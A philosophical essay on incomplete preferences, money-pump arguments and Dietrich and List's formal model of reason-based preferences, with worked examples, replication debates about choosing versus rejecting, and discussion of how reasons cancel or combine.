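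The argument resembles a paradox about vague words. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain isn't a heap. John Broome argued in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) that hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. If we gradually improve the city job, it goes from clearly worse than the village job to clearly better, and in between it is neither true nor false that it is better. On this reading, each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is one acceptable way to make "better" precise. Chang replies that we can fully settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, but if Hanna stipulated that the city job was better, she would still wonder which job to take. This seems right about Hanna, but Broome could say that she still wonders only because more depends on her answer than on whether someone counts as bald.

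Raz, Chang and Broome mainly discuss what is better, while Levi also discusses what people want. A Humean could accept that Hanna's preferences have gaps without accepting that values do. The distinction between gaps and vagueness also affects arguments about rationality. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the standard argument for transitivity depends on whether examples like the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist involve gaps or vagueness.

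### Trading down

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that they can leave people worse off by their own standards. Suppose Hanna has the improved city offer. The village school offers her a job instead, and since she doesn't prefer the city job, she agrees. The orchestra then offers her the original city job, without the solos and the free weekends. She doesn't prefer the village job to that either, so she accepts. She now has a job that is one point worse on both goals than the improved city job, although she knew from the start which offers she would get. Thornley credits this money pump to Chang.

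Hanna made both swaps between options she doesn't rank, so her preferences aren't circular, and they didn't require her to make either swap. She could have kept the improved city job, or stayed in the village. An observer who took each choice to reveal a preference would wrongly conclude that her preferences were circular.

Thornley, who asks whether advanced AI agents will have complete preferences, proposes that agents use this freedom to follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, if Hanna gives up the improved city job for the village, she will then refuse the original city job. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

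### Gustafsson's defence of the money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) agrees that the simple version doesn't force Hanna to lose anything, but constructs a longer one that he thinks does. He argues that the second of her two swaps can't have been the mistake, because by then the improved city job was gone and she didn't prefer the village job to the one she took. This relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, that only the options still available should matter to a choice. But the two swaps together were irrational, and he thinks someone with rational attitudes can make an irrational series of choices only if at least one of those choices is irrational. So the first swap must have been the mistake. Since whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later, the first swap would have been a mistake even if she had then stayed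 in the village.

This gives Hanna a rule of precaution. She shouldn't give up an option if doing so might lead her to something worse and can't lead her to anything she prefers. The rule protects her from the simple money pump, but Gustafsson shows that it exposes her to another. Suppose she will get the improved city job, which scores (11, 3), as long as she refuses four other offers. They arrive in this order:

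1. The original city job, which scores (10, 2).
2. A worse city job, which scores (9, 1).
3. The village job, which scores (3, 9).
4. A worse village job, which scores (2, 8).

Hanna works backwards from the last offer. She doesn't rank the worse village job against the improved city job, so if she gets that far she might take either. At the third offer, refusing might leave her with the worse village job and can't get her anything she prefers to the village job, so she accepts the village job under the rule of precaution. The second offer is therefore a choice between the worse city job and the village job, which she doesn't rank, so she might take either. At the first offer, refusing might leave her with the worse city job and can't get her anything she prefers to the original city job, so she accepts the original city job, even though she could have had the improved one by refusing all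 four offers.

### Do earlier offers matter?

Hanna could refuse all four offers without going against her preferences. Thornley's policy would ensure that she refused the last one, because once she had turned down the village job she wouldn't accept a worse version of it. Gustafsson has considered similar policies. He uses the name "Conservative Approach" for sticking to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, and objects that at the last offer the plan no longer gives Hanna a reason to refuse. In a comment replying to Thornley, Gustafsson says that what she could have had earlier shouldn't matter to her by then. He adds that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because she could also avoid them by completing her preferences.

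The comparison with sunk costs makes this persuasive, since we usually think people shouldn't finish a bad meal just because they have paid for it. But someone who finishes a bad meal acts against a preference, and Hanna has no preference between her options at the last offer. She can use her earlier refusal to decide between them, just as she could use a coin. Gustafsson can reply that she would also be permitted to ignore the refusal, and that she might then end up worse off without having made an irrational choice.

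Defenders of incomplete preferences should probably accept this and reject his assumption that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. Someone who puts off a dentist's appointment by one day, every day for ten years, may not make a clear mistake on any one day. Gustafsson objects that a rule about whole series can't guide anyone, because people choose at particular moments. But Hanna can adopt a policy at one moment and remember it later. Completing her preferences would protect her too, but she would have to choose a weight such as 0.5 with no reason to think it more accurate than 0.4.

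Gustafsson uses completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger forms of independence. If Hanna's gaps are rational, those arguments also fail.

Thornley's policy prevents losses but not missed gains. Suppose Hanna already has a job and can make two changes to it. The first would add 5 points for concerts and take away 3 for her parents, and the second would do the reverse. At a weight of 0.3 on concerts, the first change is worth −0.6 to her, and at 0.7 it is worth 2.6, so she doesn't rank it against leaving the job as it is. The same is true of the second change. If she turns down every change she doesn't prefer, she will turn down both, although together they would have added 2 points to each goal.

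Yudkowsky uses a similar example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) to argue for a single scale. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that if someone's trades don't fit a consistent exchange rate, they could have ended up with more of some goods and no less of the others. Wentworth and Lorell likewise argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them.

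One answer is to compare whole plans instead of single offers. Petersen formalizes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* as Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule that DiGiovanni and Clifton rely on. It extends Bradley's rule for single choices from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), where he also denies that rationality requires completeness. Petersen's agent picks a plan that is acceptable now and was not worse earlier on than any other such plan, and he gives conditions under which this agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. Hanna would rule out making neither change, because making both is better.

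Her choices may then fit a fixed weight such as 0.5. As Yudkowsky accepts, this fit wouldn't show that she was thinking of the number, let alone that it was her reason for any of those choices.

### The reasons behind the weights

A set of utility functions can show that Hanna's goals conflict and that she hasn't fixed a rate of exchange between them, which a single function conceals. But we can't tell from the set what the goals are. Because the scores change at a constant rate as the weight changes, the functions for 0.3 and 0.7 alone give the same preferences as the whole range. One gives the city job, the village job and the improved city job the values 4.4, 7.2 and 5.4, and the other gives them 7.6, 4.8 and 8.6. Each function combines the scores for concerts and parents, so neither corresponds to a single goal.

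Like Nora and Felix, Hanna and Tomas have the same utilities for different reasons. Tomas is a violinist with the same job offers and the same two utility functions as Hanna, but his goals are good pay and swimming in the sea. If Hanna's parents moved to the city, the city job would score 9 for them instead of 2. It would then beat the village job at every weight, and her gap would close. The move would make no difference to Tomas.

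Hanna also has reasons for the limits of her range. She may rule out weights above 0.7 because she promised her brother she would share the care of their parents. If he releases her from the promise, she may come to accept a weight of 0.9 too. We could describe this change by adding functions to the set, but we couldn't have predicted it from the functions she started with.

We also can't tell from the set whether she should keep thinking. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, so he distinguishes a real gap in someone's preferences from a comparison she hasn't made yet. One cellist may have a range from 0.3 to 0.7 because she has been too busy to consider what living far from her parents would be like. Another may have the same range after years of thinking about it. The first should probably visit the city and talk to her parents before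 she decides, while the second might as well toss a coin.

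## A formal model of reasons for preferences

We can predict that Hanna will change her mind if her parents move to the city, and that Tomas won't, because we know their reasons. Dietrich and List's model allows this kind of prediction by deriving a person's preferences from the considerations that motivate her and how she weighs combinations of them against each other. What motivates her can change while her way of weighing stays the same, so she can change her mind even about outcomes she already knows everything about.

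### One voter, several rankings

Dietrich and List's first worked example is about health care. Lena, a voter, is comparing four policies, which differ in whether they make health care available to everyone and whether they make it cheap for her. She has two possible reasons for ranking one policy above another, "health care is available to everyone" and "health care is cheap for me", and each is true of two of the policies. To keep the mathematics simple, Dietrich and List identify each reason with the set of alternatives it is true of.

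M is the set of reasons that motivate someone at a particular time. Lena's M can contain both reasons, only one of them, or neither, and the model assigns her a complete and transitive ranking of the policies for each case. She holds only one of these rankings at a time. The others describe how she would rank the policies if different reasons motivated her, and she may be unaware of them.

One simple way to produce the rankings is to give "available to everyone" a weight of 2 and "cheap for me" a weight of 1. A policy's score is the total weight of the reasons that are true of it and also belong to M:

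| Policy | Both reasons motivate her | Only "available to everyone" | Only "cheap for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to everyone, cheap for her | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Available to everyone, not cheap | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not available to everyone, cheap | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both reasons motivate Lena, she prefers expensive care for everyone to cheap care that leaves some people out. If she is thinking only about her own bills, she prefers the cheap care. In both cases she knows exactly what each policy would do.

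Marta's quarrel with her sister can be modeled the same way. The quarrel removes the goal of seeing her sister from M, so Lisbon's score drops from 3 to 0, but the goal keeps its weight of 3. If the two make up and the goal motivates Marta again, the model predicts that Lisbon's score will return to 3.

Some sets of reasons may be psychologically impossible. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid British blood donors with paid American ones. People thinking about payment may lose sight of the good a donation does. For people who do, no possible M contains both considerations.

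Dietrich and List suggest three accounts of how a consideration gets into M, without committing themselves to any of them. On the first, the person only has to be able to draw the relevant distinction. Nobody sorts possible worlds by whether the number of grains of sand is even, so that consideration can't motivate anyone. On the second, she must also understand what the consideration involves. The policy maker who wants cheap oil doesn't understand what war involves. On the third, a consideration motivates her when she is paying attention to it. Which account is right is a question for psychologists.

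### Two axioms and a theorem

The model has two axioms about how preferences depend on M:

- **Axiom 1.** If exactly the same motivating reasons are true of two alternatives, the agent is indifferent between them.
- **Axiom 2.** If new reasons are added to M, but none of them is true of either of two alternatives, the agent ranks those two alternatives as she did before.

Together, the axioms let us infer many rankings we haven't observed. Suppose we know only how Lena ranks the policies when both reasons motivate her, and we want to know how she would rank them if she cared only about cheapness. By Axiom 1, she would be indifferent between the two cheap policies, and also between the two expensive ones. To compare a cheap policy with an expensive one, we can use the two that don't cover everyone. "Available to everyone" is true of neither, so by Axiom 2 she ranks them the same way whether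 or not that reason motivates her. She prefers the cheap one when both reasons motivate her, so she would still prefer it if she cared only about cheapness. She would therefore rank both cheap policies above both expensive ones.

Dietrich and List prove that an agent satisfies both axioms exactly when a single *weighing relation*, a ranking of combinations of reasons, produces all her preference orders:

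under M, she ranks x at least as high as y exactly when the reasons in M that are true of x rank at least as high as the reasons in M that are true of y

Lena's weighing relation ranks both reasons together first, then "available to everyone" alone, then "cheap for me" alone, and finally no reasons.

It is easy to see that preferences of this form satisfy the axioms. If the same motivating reasons are true of two alternatives, we are comparing a combination with itself, and reasons that are true of neither alternative don't affect the comparison. The proof in the other direction has to show that her ranking of two combinations doesn't depend on which alternatives we use to find it:

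1. Suppose that, under M, the combination of motivating reasons true of x is S and the combination true of y is T. Suppose that under another set, M′, the same two combinations are true of two other alternatives, v and w.
2. Consider the reasons that belong to both M and M′. All the reasons in S and T are among them. If we cut M down to these shared reasons, we remove only reasons that are true of neither x nor y, so by Axiom 2 her ranking of x and y stays the same. Her ranking of v and w also stays the same when we cut down M′.
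3. Under the shared reasons, the combination S is true of both x and v, and T is true of both y and w. By Axiom 1, she is indifferent between x and v, and between y and w. Since her preferences are transitive, she must rank x and y the same way as v and w.
4. We can therefore say that S ranks at least as high as T whenever she ranks some alternative with S at least as high as some alternative with T. We will never get conflicting answers.

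Step 2 assumes that the shared reasons are themselves a possible M, and Dietrich and List build this assumption into the model. The weighing relation is unique except for pairs of combinations that she never has to compare.

People can use the theorem whether or not they think beliefs can support desires. On what Dietrich and List call a cognitivist reading, the weighing relation records Lena's judgments about which combinations of reasons are better. On a non-cognitivist reading, it records her dispositions to prefer some combinations to others. A Humean will choose the non-cognitivist reading, on which the relation doesn't justify Lena's preferences. It can still help explain them, because it connects her preference between two policies to a more general disposition.

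### Weights that add up and weights that don't

The weights of 2 and 1 make Lena a special case. In general, the additive version of the model has the form:

score of x = the sum of the weights of the reasons in M that are true of x

A weight can be negative. For example, "There is not enough food" would count against any alternative of which it was true. This is the familiar picture of weighing pro tanto reasons, in which each reason contributes the same amount whatever the others are.

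The theorem doesn't require the weights to add up. Marta gave a holiday with both her sister and sailing a value of 4, although the two were worth 3 and 2 separately. A weighing relation can rank such combinations as wholes. Dietrich and List point out that a reason counts for or against an alternative without qualification only when the weights add up. Otherwise, whether it counts for or against may depend on which other reasons are present, including reasons that cancel it. Philosophers call the view that the weights are separate *atomism* about reasons, and its denial *holism*.

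In his 2023 blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz calls the model a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility. He does not mean this as a serious criticism, since he is a fan of multi-attribute theory. The flexibility comes from M, because Dietrich and List let the list of attributes vary with the situation, while Keeney and Raiffa evaluate outcomes by a fixed list.

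### Three cars and a cycle

A weighing relation can have a cycle in it even though every preference order it produces is transitive. Dietrich and List illustrate this with a buyer who is considering three cars. The Monster Hummer is fast and big, the Sports Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Family Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. Her rankings are:

| Reasons that motivate her | Ranking |
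|---|---|
| Fast, big | Hummer, Beetle, Hybrid |
| Big, friendly | Hybrid, Hummer, Beetle |
| Fast, friendly | Beetle, Hybrid, Hummer |
| All three | All level |

If only one reason motivates her, she is indifferent between the two cars with the relevant feature and prefers both to the third. If none does, she is indifferent among all three.

Each of these rankings is transitive, and together they satisfy both axioms, but they imply a cycle among single reasons. When speed and size motivate her, the Beetle has only speed in its favour and the Hybrid only size, and she prefers the Beetle, so speed outranks size. When size and friendliness motivate her, the Hummer has only size in its favour and the Beetle only friendliness, and she prefers the Hummer, so size outranks friendliness. When speed and friendliness motivate her, she prefers the Hybrid, which is friendly, to the Hummer, which is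 fast, so friendliness outranks speed. No numerical weights could represent this cycle, because speed would have to weigh more than itself.

The cycle never appears in a single ranking because no car on the market has just one of the three features. When all three reasons motivate her, she always compares one pair of features with another. She compares speed alone with size alone only when friendliness is no longer in M.

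Suppose the dealer also sells a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, and an Eco-Prius that is only environmentally friendly. Under M = {fast, big}, by Axiom 1, she must be indifferent between the Ferrari and the Beetle and between the van and the Hybrid, so she prefers the Ferrari to the van. Neither is environmentally friendly, so by Axiom 2 she must still prefer the Ferrari when all three reasons motivate her. Likewise, she must prefer the van to the Prius and the Prius to the Ferrari. Her preferences among actual cars would then be cyclic, which the model doesn't allow. So with the extra cars available, she couldn't have had the rankings in the table.

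Dietrich and List's second theorem generalizes this. They call a set of possible reasons *weakly independent* if, for every consistent combination of reasons, there is an alternative of which exactly those reasons are true. (A combination is consistent if all the reasons in it are true of some alternative.) Under this condition, the axioms guarantee a weighing relation that is complete and transitive. In the proof, they take any three combinations, find an alternative that exactly matches each, and choose an M large enough to contain all the reasons involved. The agent ranks the three alternatives transitively under that M, so the weighing relation must also rank the three combinations transitively. Lena's reasons satisfy the condition because there is a policy for each of the four combinations.

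Is the car buyer irrational? None of her preferences conflict at any one time, but if somebody asked her to compare how much speed, size and friendliness matter to her, two at a time, she would probably feel that something was wrong. On the cognitivist reading she would be right, because she would be judging speed better than size, size better than friendliness, and friendliness better than speed.

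### Adding uncertainty

To cover choices whose results are uncertain, Dietrich and List apply the axioms to prospects, which assign probabilities to alternatives. They assume that under each M the agent already maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Axiom 1 stays as it was. The new Axiom 2 applies when both prospects give all the added reasons a probability of zero. If the possible reasons are weakly independent, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a single function W, which assigns a number to each combination of reasons, such that:

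utility of x under M = W(the reasons in M that are true of x)

Each M therefore has its own utility function, and all these functions come from the same W. As usual, the zero and unit of W are arbitrary.

Suppose Lena can support one of two bills, and that her weights of 2 and 1 also measure how she compares gambles. The first bill has an even chance of giving her country cheap care for everyone and an even chance of achieving nothing. The second is certain to make care cheap for her but won't cover everyone. If both reasons motivate her, the expected utilities are:

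- First bill: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5
- Second bill: 1

If only cheapness motivates her, they are:

- First bill: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Second bill: 1

Her preference reverses although every probability is unchanged. The exact weights don't matter, as long as they add up and universal access has more weight than cheapness. With weights *a* and *c*, the second bill is worth *c* in either case. The first is worth (*a* + *c*)/2 when both reasons motivate her, which is more than *c* whenever *a* is more than *c*, and *c*/2 when only cheapness does, which is less. If the weights don't add up, her preference may not reverse. For example, if universal access is worth 1.8 to her and cheap universal care 1.9, the first bill is worth 0.95 when both reasons motivate her, and she prefers the second bill either way.

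Standard decision theory is the special case in which M never changes and contains enough reasons. If M is fixed, there is only one preference order and one utility function, so Axiom 2 imposes no constraint. M contains enough reasons if any two alternatives that the agent might value differently have different motivating reasons true of them, because Axiom 1 then doesn't require the agent to be indifferent between them. If both of Lena's reasons always motivate her, a different combination of reasons is true of each of the four policies, so we can give them any utilities. If only cheapness ever motivated her, we would have to give both cheap policies the same utility.

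Anyone who maximizes expected utility fits the model for some fixed M, just as anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms can be described as trying to meet a target. Bayesians therefore lose nothing by accepting the model, but fitting it is little evidence that reasons produced a person's preferences. The model has substantive implications only when M changes. In *Reasons, rationality, and choice*, List also includes a paper on reasons for prior beliefs in the same project.

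### When the options change the reasons

So far, M has been independent of which options are available. Dietrich and List also consider people whose options affect what motivates them. Suppose the car buyer is motivated only by the features that distinguish the two cars she is comparing. Faced with the Beetle and the Hybrid, which are both environmentally friendly, she thinks about speed and size and chooses the Beetle. She chooses the Hybrid over the Hummer, ignoring size because both are big, and the Hummer over the Beetle, ignoring speed because both are fast.

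The model explains these choices, which no single preference order fits, but it doesn't justify them. She could still pay for a round of trades that left her with the car she started with, so the Bayesian objection to circular preferences applies even when we can explain why someone has them.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish this kind of context-dependence, in which the motivating considerations vary, from another kind, in which those considerations include features of the context itself. Schwarz notes that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of a biscuit. A guest may happily take a biscuit from a full plate but leave the last one because taking it would be rude. Politeness motivates her in both cases, so M hasn't changed. Bayesians can handle this case by counting "taking the last biscuit" as a different outcome from "taking one of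 many". The car buyer's case needs the model's extra flexibility, but cases like the guest's, as Schwarz points out, do not.

A series of experiments seems to provide real examples of the first kind. In one, reported in *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993), 170 people imagined serving on the jury in a custody case after a messy divorce. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, minor health problems and a lot of work-related travel. Half the people had to say which parent should get sole custody, and the other half which parent should be denied it.

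With only two parents, asking which should be awarded custody is the same as asking which should be denied it, so the share of people who award custody to Parent B and the share who deny it to Parent B should add up to about 100%. But 64% of the group asked the first question awarded custody to Parent B, and 55% of the group asked the second denied it to Parent B. Taken at face value, these figures imply that at least 19% of people would have awarded Parent B custody if asked the first question and denied it if asked the second.

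Shafir and colleagues explain this by saying that people look for reasons to choose an option when choosing, and for reasons to reject one when rejecting. Parent B provides more of both. They found a similar pattern with two holiday resorts. One was average in every way, while the other had gorgeous beaches and an ultra-modern hotel but very cold water and no nightlife. When asked which they preferred, 67% of people picked the second resort, yet 48% cancelled it when they had to give up one of two reservations.

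In Dietrich and List's terms, the question could change which reasons are in M. A juror who thinks about closeness and income when awarding custody, but about travel and health when denying it, would pick Parent B both times, even with the same weights. But Shafir and colleagues claim only that good features count for more when people choose and bad ones count for more when they reject. In the model, a reason either motivates someone or doesn't, so to describe a juror who always considers the travel but gives it more weight on one question than the other, we would have to change the weighing relation too.

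The result has a mixed record. According to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, the large Many Labs 2 project found a small effect in the opposite direction in 2018. In *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues reran eight of the original problems with 1,026 participants and found no consistent support for the result, with an average effect of about zero.

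Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the descriptions of the parents have dated. They asked people to rate each feature from −5 to 5. "Relatively stable social life", which Shafir's original pilot tests had found neutral, now averaged 2.62. Parent A was no longer a bland option but a good one. They then wrote two new versions of the problem with updated descriptions, and tested them on 552 and 564 people:

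| Version | Awarded custody to Parent B | Denied custody to Parent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| First new version | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Second new version | 67% | 52% | 119% |

These are strong results, and Shafir and Cheek registered the studies in advance. But the results can't show how much the ratings have changed, because the original ratings are no longer available.

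According to a rival explanation, the accentuation hypothesis, differences between the options count for more when people choose than when they reject. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for it, and *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) defends it. But it can't fully explain the percentages in the table. If people merely gave every difference less weight when rejecting, each person would still favour the same parent, though less strongly, and fewer than half should have denied custody to Parent B. The safest conclusion is that the form of a question can affect which considerations move people, but that this depends a lot on the details of the options.

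### Finding out what belongs to M

Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man prefers dinner at McDonald's to dinner at an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. Then "Bordeaux wine is served at dinner" becomes one of his motivating reasons. Thinking about Bordeaux gives him a more sophisticated attitude to food, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither restaurant serves wine, so by Axiom 2 his preference should have stayed the same.

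They answer that we haven't listed everything that changed. "The food is sophisticated", which is true of the vegan restaurant, must have started to motivate him as well. This is quite convincing about the diner, since it is hard to see why else he would have changed his mind. But a defender of the model could answer any counterexample by adding another reason to M. Dietrich and List recognise the worry that their account has too many degrees of freedom to be falsifiable. To test it, we need evidence about people's motivations that doesn't come from the preferences we are trying to explain. For example, we could ask diners what they look for in a restaurant before we ask them to rank any.

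What Axiom 2 rules out also depends on how we state the reasons. If we add "available to everyone" to M, Lena has to keep her ranking of the two policies that don't cover everyone, but she may change her ranking of the two that do, perhaps because she wouldn't mind paying more once everybody has care. If we add "some people have no care" instead, she has to keep her ranking of the two policies that cover everyone, so she can't change her mind about the cost of universal care. If we add both reasons at once, every policy satisfies one of them, and the axiom doesn't restrict her at all. So anyone who applies the model has to decide whether Lena is attracted by universal care or troubled by the lack of it.

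Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List don't explain what it means for a property to be in M. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We could predict your preference just as well by saying that only the colour of the cup motivates you. Swapping the cups would expose this mistake, just as the loud flat near work exposed the difference between Nora and Felix, but we still wouldn't know what it means for a property to be in M. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define the properties in M as the reasons for the agent's preferences. They then couldn't use M to explain what a reason is. This seems acceptable if they only aim to show how preferences depend on reasons, and they already describe motivational salience as a primitive notion.

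Schwarz also argues that many ordinary reasons don't belong in M. Suppose you are carrying an umbrella because it is raining. Fully described, one alternative is that it is raining, you are carrying an umbrella and you stay dry. The other is that it is raining, your hands are free and you get wet. You prefer the first because you stay dry. The rain is the same in both, and you don't want rain for its own sake. It is a reason only because it means an umbrella will keep you dry.

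He concludes that reasons have two roles. Some are features of outcomes that matter to us in themselves, and others suggest that an option will bring those features about. Dietrich and List model only the first kind. This division suits Bayesians quite well, because they already have a way to treat the second kind. A dark cloud raises your probability of getting wet without an umbrella, just as the founder's resignation lowered the engineer's probability that the start-up would succeed. Bayesians lack an account of why staying dry matters to you, and M is meant to supply one.

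### Has Lena only learned something?

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, argue that some changes in M come from experiences or psychological shifts rather than new information. A Bayesian may suspect that whenever M seems to change, the agent has really acquired information, and the paper's examples don't always make the difference clear. In one, a man who has suffered from gallstones starts to choose food for its effect on his health and loses interest in rich flavours, but he may simply have discovered what rich food does to him.

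We could find out which explanation is right by offering him two dishes that he knows to be equally healthy, one rich and one plain. If he has only learned that rich food is bad for him, he should prefer the rich dish, since it is no worse for him than the plain one. If richness is no longer in M, he should be indifferent, by Axiom 1. The two explanations predict different preferences, so a change in M is different from learning.

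In Lena's case, a Bayesian could say that she has learned how much it matters whether everyone has health care. But she already knew all the facts about what the policies would do, so the Bayesian would have to give her probabilities for claims about value as well, and would then face the difficulties with Lewis's and Broome's equations. The Bayesian would also find it hard to explain how she could lose interest in universal care again after a week of advertisements about insurance premiums, because an agent who updates by conditionalization never loses anything she has learned.

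The custody experiments, if we trust them, are even harder to explain as learning. The two groups of jurors read the same descriptions and differed only in whether they had to award custody or deny it. Perhaps jurors took the word "deny" as a hint that one parent had done something wrong, but the hint would have to be strong to turn so many of them against the parent who had a very close relationship with the child.

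Bayesians can give a better reply by accepting that M changes but denying that it changes in ideally rational people. A perfect juror would consider the closeness and the travel whichever question she was asked, and if Lena thinks universal care matters, she shouldn't forget about it when she sees an advertisement. On this view, M should always contain everything relevant, and with M fixed in that way the model reduces to standard theory. This ideal is attractive, and it seems right for the juror, but someone still has to decide what is relevant. The businessman who turned to charity after surviving a plane crash had perhaps been wrong for years about what to consider, and telling him to keep M fixed helps only if his M was right to begin with.

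### Good reasons and bad weights

The model doesn't determine whether Lena ought to care about universal access, or whether she ought to give it twice the weight of her own costs. The theorems apply equally well to someone who ranks policies by how much they annoy her neighbours. Dietrich and List accept this, saying that the model provides only "a formal calculus" and that we need a normative theory to supply the reasons and weights that people ought to have.

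The same mathematics can also describe the reasons that ought to count. We replace M with N, the set of these reasons, and each N then determines an ideal preference order, the one the agent ought to have. Her actual preferences are justified if her motivating reasons are the right ones, or at least permissible, and she weighs them acceptably. They are merely justifiable if some permissible set of reasons and some acceptable weighing would lead to the same preferences, even though she didn't arrive at them that way. For example, a politician who votes for universal care to please a donor has merely justifiable preferences, because concern for the sick could lead to the same vote. He will probably cite that concern when he defends his vote.

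Separating M from the weighing relation also lets us distinguish two kinds of mistake. Suppose Lena and Jonas both prefer cheap care for some people to expensive care for everyone. Lena gives universal access a weight of 2 and cheapness a weight of 1, but she considers only cheapness. Jonas considers both, and gives universal access a weight of 1 and cheapness a weight of 2. If we think universal access matters more, then Lena's mistake is leaving out a reason that she weighs correctly, and Jonas's is giving the reasons the wrong weights.

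A friend who wants to change their minds should therefore approach each of them differently. She might take Lena to meet someone who can't afford a doctor, or remind her that such people exist. Jonas has already thought about them, so she will have to argue that their needs matter more than his bills. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change how people weigh reasons, as well as which reasons motivate them, although they note that moral philosophers argue about the importance of different reasons all the time.

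When people share all their information and still disagree, standard theory offers little beyond a procedure such as voting. Dietrich and List suggest that a group could consider the reasons behind its members' preferences as well as the preferences themselves. They haven't worked out how, and the group would presumably need some agreement about which reasons are acceptable. For instance, a committee that refused to count preferences based on spite would need a reason for excluding spite, and that reason couldn't come from anyone's weighing relation.

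## Reasons that cancel or change other reasons

Lena's two reasons have separate weights, so we can add the weights to find what any health policy is worth to her. Many reasons don't combine so simply. One reason can cancel another or change how much it matters, and a list of weights may not show which has happened.

### Outweighing and cancelling

Suppose a cup looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If you then notice a red light shining on it, the cup's appearance no longer supports that belief. The light isn't evidence that the cup is some other colour, since a red cup would look red in it too. The philosopher John Pollock, who made this kind of example famous, called the light an *undercutting* defeater. If a friend tells you instead that the cup isn't red, her testimony is a *rebutting* defeater, which may outweigh the cup's appearance but doesn't cancel it. The Stanford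 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines its subject as reasoning that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so new information can defeat it.

Bayesians can describe the difference quite well. Suppose a fifth of the cups in a shop are red. In ordinary light a red cup always looks red, and a cup of another colour looks red one time in twenty. The probability that a red-looking cup is red is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.83. Under the red light every cup looks red, so the probability goes back to 0.2. Suppose instead that the light is ordinary, but your friend says the cup isn't red, and she is 25 times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. The probability then falls from 0.83 to about 0.17.

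The two results are close, but the cup's appearance matters only in the second case. If you had heard your friend without seeing the cup, the probability would have been about 0.01. Under the red light, it is 0.2 whether or not you look at the cup.

Reasons for action can lose their force in the same way. A promise to help someone move house is normally a reason to help, but perhaps it is no reason at all if he forced you to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls the coercion a *disabler*, because it cancels the reason. Other facts only change a reason's strength. Your reason to help someone in trouble may be weaker if the trouble is his own fault, and stronger if nobody else is around.

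Holists about reasons accept such examples, and think that a reason for an act in one context can even be a reason against it in another. Atomists, who think each reason has a fixed weight, could say that your reason for keeping a promise is "I promised freely" rather than "I promised", so a forced promise doesn't give you that reason. This keeps the weights fixed, but we add the word "freely" only because we already think that coercion cancels promises.

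Holists also appeal to special relationships. Suppose you can save either your daughter or two other children. Most people think you may save your daughter, and holists explain this by saying that being her parent amplifies your reason to save her. An atomist could count the relationship as an additional reason with its own weight. Both explanations give the right answer here, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

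### Heat and rain

Two reasons can also interact without either cancelling the other. *"Adding Up" Reasons* (Nair 2021) discusses Henry Prakken's example of a runner for whom heat and rain are each reasons not to go running, but are less unpleasant together than either is alone. We could give heat a weight of −2, rain −3, and the combination −1. Adding the separate weights would wrongly give −5.

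We can avoid the error by giving each whole combination its own weight, as Dietrich and List's weighing relation allows. *The composition of reasons* (Brown 2014) defends a view of this kind, on which several reasons form a larger reason and their combined weight is the weight of that larger reason. But as with Marta's holiday with both her sister and sailing, the total doesn't show which reason altered which. Perhaps the runner welcomes rain on a hot day because it cools her. Heat then still counts −2, but rain counts +1. Or perhaps she welcomes heat on a wet day because it stops her getting chilled, so that rain still counts −3 and heat counts +2. Both explanations give −1, but they predict different reactions to warm rain. It won't help if she wants rain to cool her, but she won't mind it if she wants heat to prevent a chill.

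Addition does work in some cases. In another of Nair's examples, a restaurant and a cinema lie across a bridge with a $25 toll. If dinner and the film are worth $15 each to you, neither justifies the toll alone, but together they do. But if the only film and the only free table are at the same time, you can't enjoy both, so you should stay at home. Addition also fails when reasons overlap. Sher considers a treatment that would prolong a patient's life by at least two years, and therefore also by at least one year. Adding the weights of these two facts would count the first year twice.

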